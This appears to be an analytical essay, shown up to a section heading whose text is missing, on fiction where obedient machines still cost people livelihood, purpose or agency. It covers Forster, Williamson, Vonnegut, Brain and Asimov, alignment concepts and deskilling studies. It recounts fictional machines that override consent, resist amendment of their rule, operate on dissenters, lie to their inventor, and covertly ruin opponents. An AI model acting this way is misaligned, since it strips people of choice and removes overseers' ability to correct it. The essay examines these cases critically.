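# Fiction in Which Machines Obey and People Still Lose Their Purpose or Power

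## What obedient automation is and what people can lose under it

Obedient automation means machines that do what their owner, manager or designer asked, without revolt or deceit. For more than a century, fiction writers have imagined how such machines could still leave most people poorer, idle or without a say in their own lives. Six works show the range: E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952), Frederik Pohl's *The Midas Plague* (1954), Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), and a scenario from 2026 about who would buy what machines make.

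In an episode of *Player Piano*, a machine does what its inventor built it to do, and he loses his job because of it. Bud Calhoun, a compulsive inventor, manages the petroleum terminal in Ilium, New York, ten years after a war in which engineers learned to run factories with almost no workers. He has the fourth-highest-paid job in Ilium, and he has built a gadget that does it for him. "Does it a whole lot better than Ah did it," he says. His employer then eliminates the whole job classification, which puts seventy-two people, including Bud, out of work. He receives five hundred dollars from the suggestion scheme, its biggest award of the year. His friend Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works, thinks Bud belongs in design, but an aptitude test found no talent for it, and employers see the result on his personnel card wherever he applies. Within minutes, Bud is sketching a box of buttons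 and lights that could decide which visitors to let through the factory gate, and the secretary who now makes those decisions, and who has been trying to find him a job, starts to cry.

An engineer would find nothing to fix, because the gadget works as its designer intended and the terminal runs better than before. Bud himself is both proud of the gadget and sorry about it.

A machine can fit the definition without thinking, or even computing very much. Some of the lathes in the same novel obey by replaying a loop of tape, on which Proteus and two other young engineers had years earlier recorded the hand movements of a machinist called Rudy Hertz. A machine that eventually breaks down, as Forster's does, also fits the definition, because breaking down is not rebelling.

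### Obedient to whom?

The word "obedient" leaves open whom the machine obeys, though, and a machine can obey one person while overruling another. Readers disagree about whether these stories describe a failure of machines or of people largely because they make different assumptions about whom the machine obeys.

The most obvious person to lose under obedient automation is its user, as in *The Machine Stops*. The story's people live underground in private rooms where, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a global Machine satisfies every bodily need and leaves them free for intellectual pursuits. They get what they ask for, but getting it for long enough harms them.

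In *Manna*, workers use a machine that serves the company's founder. Burger-G, a fictional hamburger chain, commissions software to replace its store managers, and the software talks each employee through every task over a headset. The fifteen-year-old narrator finds this easy enough, since the voice never shouts at him and he can listen to music in the background. His father tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot", the eyes and hands of a machine that exists so that the chain's founder can make $20 million a year. The chain cuts more than 3,000 of its better-paid store staff, mostly managers and assistant managers, and saves nearly $100 million a year from that change alone.

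The robots in Williamson's *With Folded Hands* follow a fixed rule rather than orders from a user or owner. The rule is to serve people and guard them from harm, and nobody can persuade the robots to abandon it. Of the six works, this one comes closest to depicting a misspecified objective, a goal that leaves out something the machine's makers wanted. The robots still count as obedient because they follow their rule very literally.

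Other machines obey an arrangement that nobody in particular directs, such as a production plan, a market or a book of regulations. *Player Piano* probably fits best here, although one could argue that its machines obey their owner. An official in the novel insists that private industry owns and manages the machines and that a committee of its leaders coordinates them. But when Bud asks for work, Proteus, who has the highest income in the city, cannot give him any. The Works already has its permitted number of engineers in each grade, the personnel machines will reject one more, and Proteus has no "real say about who's taken on". A computer in Carlsbad Caverns estimates how many refrigerators the economy can absorb, headquarters sends the order down, and the managers set the controls. *The Midas Plague*, in which abundance becomes a burden on the people who must use it up, also belongs here.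 So does the 2026 scenario, because no single firm is responsible for finding buyers for everything that machines produce.

The sorting is rough, as *Manna* shows. Within a few years of the first installation, nearly every American business with a large minimum-wage staff has bought Manna or something like it because, Brain explains, they had to in order to compete. Owners who must install the machine to stay in business are not fully in control either.

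### Livelihood, purpose and agency

People can lose their livelihood, purpose or agency under obedient automation. Livelihood is a person's means of getting income and goods. Purpose is having something to do that one values and that others need. Agency is the ability to make choices that change one's own life or one's society. In fiction these losses tend to occur together, but each can occur without the others.

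An invented example shows the loss of livelihood most clearly. A baker's shop closes because a factory bakes more cheaply. The baker then cooks unpaid for a neighbourhood kitchen and sits on the town council, and so has lost an income and little else.

For purpose, Vonnegut has a better example than anyone could invent. A foreign dignitary, the Shah of Bratpuhr, looks out of a limousine at a road gang and asks who owns these slaves. His guide from the State Department explains that they are citizens, with free speech, freedom of worship and the vote. They used to control machines in the Ilium Works; machines now control themselves better, so the government employs the men and pays them out of taxes on machines and on incomes. Within the novel all of this is true. It is also true that some forty men are standing around one pothole. Later a member of such a crew, a former millwright, repairs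 Proteus's car with a gasket he cuts from the sweatband of his own hat. He accepts five dollars and remarks that it is the first money he has earned in five years. He has drawn government pay all that time, and evidently does not count it. (How much his vote is worth in a country run this way is a fair question, so the line between purpose and agency is not perfectly clean.)

Brian, a shop worker in *Manna*, has roughly the opposite trouble. He has a wage, and his work is useful: the shelves are full, the floors are spotless, and customers who need help get it if they stand still for a minute or so. But instructions through his headset determine where he walks, when he rests and how long he may spend with a customer, which is less than thirty seconds. He can work a full shift without seeing a colleague. He can quit, but he would have to wear a headset at his next job too, and that employer's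 software would have his performance record.

These losses are separable, but one can still cause another. In Brain's story, the loss of agency also damages people's livelihoods. Once every other employer runs the same system, workers must choose between the minimum wage and nothing, so no employer has a reason to offer more. Restoring people's livelihoods does not restore their agency. By the fourth chapter, people live in cheap welfare dormitories that give them a roof and a cafeteria but little choice about either.

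The distinctions matter most when someone proposes a remedy. A guaranteed income would help the baker and do almost nothing for Brian while he keeps his job. A guaranteed job wouldn't help the road gang, because they already have one.

### How a machine can do what its owner wants and still do harm

AI safety researchers use the term "intent alignment" for the kind of obedience that Manna displays. An intent-aligned system tries to do what the person or organisation directing it wants. It may be clumsy or mistaken, but it has no aim of its own that competes with theirs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar account of alignment in an interview quoted in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, saying that AI systems should be "aligned with what the people building them are seeking to achieve". According to the essay, those builders are private companies, above all OpenAI and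 Anthropic.

The definition mentions only the system and the person directing it. If that person wants something that would badly harm a third party, a perfectly aligned system will still help. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether a system accomplishes the goals of the entity operating it, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on larger groups or society, including externalities (harms to people outside the arrangement). Failures of direct alignment call for more robust engineering. Failures of social alignment typically come from a conflict between what an individual wants and what is good for the group, so the paper proposes addressing them through governance, both by enforcing existing norms on developers and operators and by designing new norms that apply to the AI systems themselves.

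*Manna* illustrates the difference. During the trial at the first restaurant, men from head office spend about three months watching the staff and fixing bugs. Each fix brings the software closer to what Burger-G ordered, and productivity nearly doubles. Better engineering makes the system good enough to spread, and its spread hurts the workers. This requires no malice in the software and little in the company, which had set out to get clean restrooms and accurate orders.

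The narrow definition of "alignment" separates two problems, a machine that disobeys its owner and an owner whose wishes are bad for other people. Solving the first might well make the second worse. One can object that the definition is too narrow, since some writers use the word for systems that advance human values generally. That use is legitimate, and by that standard Manna is misaligned and there is no puzzle, but it puts both problems under one name.

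### Revolt, ease and obsolescence

In revolt stories, the danger is that the machines turn against people. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", a factory mass-produces artificial workers. According to Taylor and Dorin, a scientist's experiments in giving the workers feelings such as pain and irritability lead them to despise their human masters and rise up. Stories about obedient machines begin with the same kind of cheap workforce, which replaces people and follows orders, but leave out the uprising.

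Dihal, a Cambridge scholar of stories about AI, argues in a lecture that the humanlike qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also let it choose not to. If so, a very capable machine may not be fully obedient. The argument has some force against Williamson's robots, which can do anything a person can, but much less against Vonnegut's factory and Brain's opening chapters, which need little more than a tape loop or a program that schedules restroom cleaning.

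In *Gnirut*, Viganò and Sempreboni (2018) sketch a television episode in which a child wants to be a pilot and learns that the law now bars people from flying, for their own protection. They comment that people would first hope that the system does not attack them, and would then have to work out what to do with their lives.

The scholarly name for the obedient kind of story comes from Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They surveyed 300 works, fictional and nonfictional, and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

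| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: machines that fulfil one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn on their makers |

*R.U.R.* is in the bottom row. *Player Piano* and *Manna* are stories of ease and obsolescence. In this pair, the hope and the fear can be about the same event, because a machine that frees people from work also takes away their jobs.

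This fear was at least as familiar to the public as the fear of revolt. For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about all eight ideas. More respondents recognised obsolescence (55%) than any other idea, including uprising (44%), and 51% said obsolescence concerned them. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because the description of obsolescence combined jobs, relationships and socialising, which the researchers acknowledge was an oversight.

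Cave and Dihal's scheme fits the six works imperfectly. They hold that the idea of control links each hope to its fear. The link is easy to see in an uprising, where people lose control of the machine. In *Manna*, however, somebody has control from the start, and the same software brings ease to the founder of Burger-G and obsolescence to his managers. "Obsolescence" also describes some losses better than others. Bud and the road gang are obsolete, but Brian is not, because the software depends on his legs and eyes throughout his shift.

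Storytellers may have seen something that formal analysts of AI risk, focused on machines that escape control, overlooked until the thesis of gradual disempowerment (that people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces them, with no takeover) appeared in 2025. This is uncertain for two reasons. First, a story isn't evidence for its own premises. The men around the pothole are listless because Vonnegut wrote them that way, and whether people with an income and no needed work really fare badly is a question for studies of work and well-being. Second, the analysts may have overlooked less than this suggests, depending on what they had written by 2019 about machines that stay under control.

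## The Machine Stops (1909): dependence and lost skill

E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, published in a magazine in 1909, is the oldest of the six works. In it, Forster claims that people who let a machine do something for them lose the ability to do it themselves, and in time cannot manage without the machine. Researchers can partly check this claim. Forster reprinted the story in *The Eternal Moment, and Other Stories* (1928), among pieces that he described as fantasy and had written before 1914.

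### A button for every want

Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, lives alone underground in a small hexagonal room with an armchair, a reading desk and no window. She presses buttons to get food, clothing, music and literature, or to raise a warm bath out of the floor. She knows several thousand people and sees them on a glowing plate that she holds in her hands. Her lectures last ten minutes, and she and her audience stay in their chairs throughout. Her son Kuno lives on the other side of the earth in a room like hers.

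Every desk holds a copy of the Book of the Machine, a manual of hundreds of millions of pages with instructions on what to press in any situation. The Central Committee publishes the Book, decides who may become a parent, and can sentence people to Homelessness, which means expelling them to the surface, where the air kills them. The Mending Apparatus carries out repairs, and a separate committee is responsible for it.

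Vashti is mostly content with all this, although after a lecture goes badly she sometimes applies for euthanasia.

### From comfort to collapse

People lose their physical strength first. A passenger boarding an airship drops his Book. In his room the floor would have lifted it back to him, but the gangway has no such mechanism, so he feels his arm muscles to find out how they failed. The others walk on board, and Vashti treads on the pages. By this time weakness is a policy as well as a side effect of comfort. The authorities examine every infant and kill those likely to grow strong, reasoning that an athlete could never be happy in one of these rooms.

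The loss of knowledge is less sinister. The Machine's designers left full directions, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. The narrator explains that the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's, until nobody alive understands "the monster as a whole". This is ordinary division of labour, and it does no harm while the Machine works. Direct observation also falls out of fashion. When the Committee abolishes the respirators people need to visit the surface, a few lecturers protest that they can no longer reach their subject matter. They soon find that a lecture on the sea is just as well received when they compile it from earlier ones.

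People revere the Machine more as they understand it less. Early in the story Vashti kisses the Book in private, half ashamed, and insists to Kuno that she worships nothing. Years later people pray openly to the Book, the lifts or the Mending Apparatus, and anyone who rejects a minimum creed risks Homelessness. The Central Committee announces each change, but according to the narrator it is yielding to a pressure whose source no one knows. By the end, the Machine that seemed to serve its users looks more like an arrangement that nobody directs.

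The Machine then begins to develop faults. Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music and complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises a repair shortly. When she threatens to go to the Central Committee, she learns that it accepts no personal complaints. She must complain through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus itself, which will forward the complaint in its turn. She asks whether others have complained, but the committee declines to answer because the question is "unmechanical".

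Red tape is part of the trouble, but by now there may also be nobody left who can fix the fault. A complaint can still work if the complainant has an alternative, such as leaving or doing the repair herself, but Vashti has none. The committee keeps the complaints separate, so she can't find out how widespread the fault is. Eventually she stops minding and hears the sigh as part of the melody. Other people get used to mouldy fruit, stinking bath water and bad rhymes from the poetry machine.

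People cannot get used to going without sleep, so the trouble becomes serious when beds fail to appear all over the world. Even then, the crowd first assumes that somebody has been meddling and wants to kill him. The committee calms them by admitting that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and a famous lecturer urges everyone to be patient with it after all it has done for them. As the light fades, people talk of a provisional dictatorship, and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. When communications finally stop, the silence alone kills thousands, because no one has ever lived without the Machine's hum. Vashti and Kuno find each other in a dark tunnel shortly before an airship crashes into the city and kills them.

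### Whether the Machine disobeys

Some passages suggest that the Machine no longer obeys people. Kuno tells his mother, Vashti, that people built the Machine to do their will but "we cannot make it do our will now", and the narrator says that no one confessed it was out of hand. It refuses Vashti's requests for euthanasia. A medical apparatus once drops from the ceiling and pins her to her chair. Long white worms, part of the Mending Apparatus, drag Kuno back from the surface, and by his account one of them kills a woman who came to help him.

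Each of these can be explained without rebellion. The rules forbid the death rate to exceed the birth rate. Kuno had telegraphed his mother's doctor. The worms came to deal with a hole that was leaking the city's air, and they cleared away everything movable around it, including brushwood, ferns and Kuno. The woman's death is the hardest to excuse, and an engineer today might well blame a misspecified objective. But the Machine never deceives anyone or pursues a purpose of its own, and it stops because it wears out.

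Kuno's complaint is still fair, because people can have anything there is a button for, but they cannot change the buttons. Vashti would like a smaller bed, but beds are the same size everywhere, and offering another size would require vast alterations to the Machine. A machine can carry out every order it accepts and still be beyond anyone's control if nobody can change which orders it accepts.

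### Kuno's way out

When Kuno says he has been outside, his mother does not understand why he is in trouble, because visiting the surface is still legal with a permit and a respirator. His offence is to have "found out a way of my own", a phrase he has to repeat because it means nothing to her. He could have gone legally, but he wanted to get there by his own decision and effort, and the system makes no provision for that.

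Kuno also had to become capable of reaching the surface on his own. He began by pacing the railway platform outside his room until he had recovered a sense of near and far, where "near" meant a place he could reach quickly on foot. He exercised until he could hold a pillow at arm's length for many minutes. Then he climbed a disused ventilation shaft in the dark and jumped for a handle he could not see, which might not have been there. Agency in this episode depends on skill, because someone with Vashti's muscles could not have made Kuno's choice.

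Kuno breaks the rules but still depends on the Machine. He loses his respirator and survives in a grassy hollow only because air from the Machine has leaked into it. At the end he tells Vashti that he has met people living on the surface, but the narrator never shows them.

### Butler before Forster, Bernal after him

Forster acknowledged the influence of Samuel Butler, as Taylor and Dorin note in their history. In *Erewhon* (1872), Butler worried that machines would make people's powers so equal that natural selection would no longer favour the able-bodied, and the human body might become "purely rudimentary". He thought people were driving this process because they expected to profit from every improvement in machinery. Seven years earlier, in a newspaper letter, he had been more hopeful, arguing that machines were extensions of the body and would improve the species. The crystallographer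 J. D. Bernal expressed a similar hope in his 1929 essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*. He imagined self-repairing globes in space, about ten miles across, each housing twenty or thirty thousand people who would gradually replace parts of their bodies with synthetic ones. They would depend on machinery as completely as Forster's characters do, but Bernal regarded this as progress and thought that people's distaste for mechanisation was among the main obstacles. Much of the disagreement may arise because Bernal's colonists build new globes and so presumably still understand the old ones.

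### Skill loss among doctors

The people in Forster's story undergo deskilling, which means they lose abilities because a machine now exercises them. Medicine offers an unusually direct test of this effect. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

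Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the best-known study in August 2025. Zhou (2025) describes its design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and then did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, performed these 1,443 examinations. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, which Zhou also mentions, doctors' eyes travelled less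 across the screen when the software was running, which hints at how this could happen.

The study has weaknesses. It was observational, and it is unclear whether chance alone decided which of the later patients went without AI. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but not statistically significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The patients also differed between the two periods. The later group contained more men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, so this difference should have raised detection, which makes the result more striking. In the passage that HMP Global Learning Network quotes, the researchers conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection.

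A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study, according to the author list at UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*.

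| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to rely on the software, which would have left them little skill to lose. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The trial also has little data where it matters most, because some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14. They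 were still learning throughout, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI held up over three years and improved among those who were already good at it. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring, though three years of practice may again account for some of the improvement. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed AI in clinical reasoning more broadly and concluded that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm from reliance is. The same seems true of deskilling, since a short-term loss among some experienced doctors is plausible but nobody has shown a permanent one.

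### When giving up a skill is worth it

People have always handed skills over to tools, and have usually gained by it. Some evidence from medicine supports this. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. In a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez describes, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A patient whose doctor uses the software may not care how well that doctor would do without it. But Zhou's own hospital tried a similar system for three months, saw no significant benefit and did not continue with it.

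An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' reactions, said one could ask who cares, as long as doctors find more cancer. But the expert said one could also worry that a biased AI, left unsupervised, would make its mistakes on a massive scale.

The reply begins to fail with the second worry. Handing over a skill is much safer when people do not need that skill to notice that the tool is failing. A student who can no longer spell without autocorrect, a case that comes up in the literature on deskilling, has lost little, since autocorrect is nearly always available and a dictionary will settle any doubt. A missed adenoma is different, because neither doctor nor patient can see that anything has gone wrong. To catch the software's mistake, the doctor needs the skill that using the software may weaken. Sánchez reports that in experiments, readers'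 accuracy fell sharply when the AI made wrong suggestions or missed a cancer.

Depending on a tool is also safer when people can cope until someone repairs it. If the Norwegian result holds up, doctors who lose their software could carry on more or less as before. But even the inexperienced doctors in that trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it started, so it cannot show what would happen to doctors who trained with AI from their first day. Forster's characters are closer to those doctors, since they never had the skills they turn out to need. A profession can guard against this. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has issued a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that covers how doctors should maintain their competence as well as acquire it. The authorities in Forster's world do the reverse and abolish the respirators.

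A deeper objection is that some losses are not worth any gain. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. As it improves, people let it make more of their decisions, because deciding for themselves would bring worse results. Institutions come to prefer the AI's judgement to people's, and people's ability to decide weakens from disuse. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over an adult's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years while continuing to tour the world.

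Krook acknowledges a strong safety case for driverless cars. According to insurance data, Waymo's cars have 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. But a car built to prevent harm might refuse to take its passenger to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. Krook's argument relies heavily on the premise that no benefit makes up for lost autonomy. Someone who thinks freedom and safety can be traded against each other could regret missing the party and still accept the car.

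The comparison with conservatorship is also imperfect because a court imposes a guardian, whereas people in Krook's future, like those in Forster's, give up their decisions a few at a time and for sensible reasons. Delegating a decision need not reduce people's autonomy if they can take it back. That depends partly on whether they still know how to make it, and the evidence that people lose this ability is weaker than the evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy. Krook cites a Microsoft survey of 319 knowledge workers, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their effort and did not show that anyone had become worse at thinking. Taking a decision back also requires somebody with the power to return it. Spears could ask a judge to end her conservatorship, but Vashti had no such person and could only complain to the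 Committee of the Mending Apparatus.

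## With Folded Hands (1947): service that forbids people to act

In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands*, the inventor of the machines lives over the hero's garage, but even he can't change them. The story first appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in 1947, and Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time* reprints it.

### A rival shop and a free trial

Underhill sells androids, a clumsy kind of household robot, in the small town of Two Rivers. His own android takes orders only if he speaks slowly and in the right rhythm, and it clears away dinner before anyone has eaten. One afternoon, when he has payments due that he cannot make, he finds a new shop on a lot that had been vacant. It offers perfect robots, called humanoids, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The humanoids are small, black and graceful, and they run the shop without any human staff. A single brain,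 the Central, controls them all from a distant planet called Wing IV.

The motto is also the humanoids' rule, which they call the Prime Directive. The next morning, a humanoid brings Underhill a form that would assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. He says he prefers to take care of himself. It replies that this is no longer necessary and he has no real choice.

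The humanoids take over through commerce and the law. One of Underhill's salesmen quits because his new humanoid has told him he needn't work. A customer wants a refund on an android bought the week before. The bank, impressed by the Institute's deposit, stops lending to Underhill and later has him declared bankrupt. By then all the judges and attorneys have humanoid assistants, and within days a humanoid crew is bulldozing his shop. Up to this point, much of the story resembles Bud Calhoun's in Player Piano.

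Underhill's wife, Aurora, has meanwhile accepted a free trial. The humanoid cooks, does her hair and gives their daughter a music lesson, and she is delighted. Then it begins to take things away. Aurora may not cook, because stoves are hot and knives are sharp. It takes her needles, her car and her novels, which deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. It also takes her sweets, because the slightest excess weight shortens life. Their son Frank loses his football and skates. Underhill cannot open the new doors, which have no knobs, and he may not turn on a tap in case somebody tries to drown himself. When he asks bitterly about wooden blocks, the humanoid tells him that they are dangerously hard but that he may have plastic ones.

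### The inventor in the garage apartment

The Underhills' lodger, an ailing old man called Sledge, built the humanoids. He once taught atomic theory on Wing IV, where he discovered a new physical force. Weapons based on it wiped out most life on the planet. Sledge then set out to make machines that nobody could use for war or crime, working alone on a burnt island continent. He had already met politicians and soldiers who wanted robots without such limits, so he designed the Central to protect the Prime Directive from all human meddling.

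Sledge was pleased with the result for years. He lived at the Central, which the humanoids let no one else approach, and planned how to introduce the service with the least opposition. Then a man got into his office, scraped and bleeding, and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away to operate on his brain, and when Sledge next saw him, he was grinning and whispering that he liked the humanoids. They told Sledge that many people had needed surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Directive. He toured the planet and found people sitting idle. The humanoids had forbidden science as dangerous, and they could answer any question a scholar might ask. When he went back to amend the Directive, they put him on a ship and sent him into exile.

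Sledge is building a weapon in the garage apartment. It should set off a nuclear reaction in the seas of Wing IV and destroy the Central. Underhill smuggles a lathe out of his basement and makes parts for the weapon. When Sledge aims the beam, the humanoids across the alley keep working. One of them breaks in and explains that they have always known about the project. They have shielded the Central, and they let him finish because they want to use his device as a source of power.

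Sledge collapses. After an operation he remembers nothing about inventing the humanoids, and one of them tells Underhill that a brain tumour had given Sledge delusions. Terrified, Underhill says he is perfectly happy and doesn't need an operation, then rides home with his hands folded on his knees.

### Where obedience to people stops

The humanoids follow many orders. When Underhill tells the first one to get out of his kitchen, it stays because his wife has accepted the trial, but it says it will go if she asks. Later he finds her in tears, wanting to be rid of them all. By then her consent no longer matters, and the humanoid beside him answers that its function is to serve all men, forever.

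The motto gives no rule for cases where obeying a person conflicts with guarding them. In practice guarding wins, even when the difference in risk is tiny. One can think of the humanoids as comparing options by risk first and considering a person's wishes only to break a tie. Two options hardly ever carry exactly the same risk, so those wishes almost never count. Eating a sweet is very slightly riskier than not eating one, so the humanoids forbid it however much Aurora wants it. If they had ignored risks below some threshold, people could have gone back to many of their everyday activities.

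Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, an essay that compares Williamson with Isaac Asimov, argues that the humanoids' motto makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov explicitly ranks his laws. The First forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and the Second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the First. If even the slightest harm counted, robots following those two laws could restrict people as the humanoids restrict the Underhills in their own house.

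Sledge, who invented the humanoids, had given himself an exemption that protects his privacy but gives him no control over their purpose. They may not touch him, enter the place where he lives or interfere with his freedom unless he asks them to. When he collapses, they will not help him until he gives up the exemption. Yet they had already overpowered him once, when he tried to reach the relays that held the Prime Directive, and they break in when he uses his weapon. One explains that his freedom is "subordinate to the Prime Directive".

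The ending makes it harder to call the humanoids obedient, because they lie about the tumour to protect their rule. If obedience rules out deceiving anyone, the last scenes would not count as obedient automation.

### A goal with something missing

Sledge says of the Prime Directive, "I had never meant it to be applied so thoroughly." He wanted people to be safe and happy but also free to work, play and take risks, and he misspecified the machines' objective by leaving that freedom out.

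A rough way to distinguish this harm from the one in *Manna* is to ask whether the person who set the goal, after seeing everything that followed, would say it was what they wanted. Sledge says no and spends nearly fifty years on the run from his own machines, while the founder of Burger-G would presumably say yes. Technical researchers later took up problems like Sledge's, notably in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Such problems suit technical research because the designer wants them fixed.

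The result of the test depends on when Sledge is asked. Before the attempt on his life, he would have said that the humanoids were just what he wanted. After his operation he approves of them again, and remarks that, whoever designed them, "they're pretty wonderful". A machine can therefore pass this test by changing its maker's mind, without getting any better.

A better rule would not have undone all the harm, either. Underhill lost his customers to a superior product before the humanoids had forbidden him anything. His daughter Gay, who had dreamed of being a great musician, gives up the violin although no one has banned it. Her new teachers are so good that she could never equal them, however hard she practised. "It just isn't any use," she tells her father. Sledge's amendment would return Frank's skates, but it would leave Gay with the same reason to stop. (Whether people really lose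 heart like this is a question for the evidence on purpose without work.)

So the story contains both kinds of failure. The bans come from a badly written goal, but any machines that did everything better than people and cost nothing would probably discourage Gay and bankrupt Underhill, even if their goal were written perfectly.

### Asimov's gentler machines

"The Evitable Conflict", in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is set in a peaceful future where people can still open their own doors. Four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, plan the economy, and unemployment and famine have disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, thinks the question of who owns the factories has become obsolete, because any owner would follow the Machines' directions as the wisest course.

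Byerley is worried about small errors. World Steel has produced 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a plant that grows food in Tientsin is laying people off. He asks for a check on the Machines, but the director of research says no human could carry one out. Mathematicians designed a brain that helped them design a more complicated one, and the Machines are the result of ten such steps. Byerley then has the steel figures and a Machine's earlier answer put to that Machine. It replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

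His regional officials are fairly relaxed. One admits that his post is mostly a sinecure and mentions a factory owner whom the Machine failed to warn about a more efficient competitor. The owner lost his plant and now works for the competitor, with less pay and responsibility. Another official calls the Machine a labour-saving device that people could do without if they had to, though perhaps not as well or as quickly.

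The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the errors are deliberate. They hurt people connected with the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. The Machines have extended the First Law to cover humanity as a whole, and they judge that humanity needs them. They therefore make a few opponents lose their positions, and keep quiet about it to avoid resistance. Calvin finds this wonderful, while Byerley finds it horrible (Deseret News, 2026).

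Underhill knows which rule governs him and could probably predict the next ban, but he cannot alter the rule. People in Byerley's world live far more freely, but they cannot tell whether a machine has made a mistake or a deliberate decision. In one respect this leaves them worse off than Underhill, because a man who loses his factory to what looks like ordinary competition does not know that he has anything to object to.

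### Whether to accept the care

Sledge's history is much of the case for accepting the humanoids' service. People on Wing IV were free, and they used their freedom to destroy nearly everything alive there. Someone who had survived that might gladly give up driving and sweets for a guarantee that it would never happen again. Asimov's Machines offer a better deal, since they also prevent war and people give up much less. Calvin adds that humanity never controlled its future, because economic and natural forces always shaped people's choices, and that the Machines are at least trying to do people good.

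Sledge lies in his hospital bed with pink cheeks, no headache and no regrets. Anyone who believes that only feeling happy matters will find it hard to explain what he has lost that was worth staying miserable to keep.

One reply is that freedom matters in itself. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, celebrates the story for the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gave it a Hall of Fame award in 2018. Like Krook's argument about autonomy, this reply will not persuade someone willing to trade freedom for safety.

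Another objection to the humanoids' rule applies even if happiness is all that matters. The humanoids operate on people who stay unhappy, so a frightened man has good reason to say that things are wonderful, as Underhill does. A man who has had the operation will say so too. As a result, nobody can learn from what people say whether the service is good for them.

Asimov's Machines do something similar but milder when they weaken the people most likely to complain. This also partly answers Calvin, because droughts and markets constrain everybody without singling out the people organising against them.

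In *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, McCaffery (1991) suggested that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes constricting, even a seat belt, and Williamson agreed. But drivers can object to a seat-belt law and voters can repeal it, as they can most protective rules. A way to repeal the Prime Directive would also have let the next warlord turn the humanoids into soldiers. Sledge might have made the rule amendable only with the consent of a great many people, but by then he had lost his faith in people and trusted a rule that he thought would never need changing.

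### What Williamson said later, and the second ending

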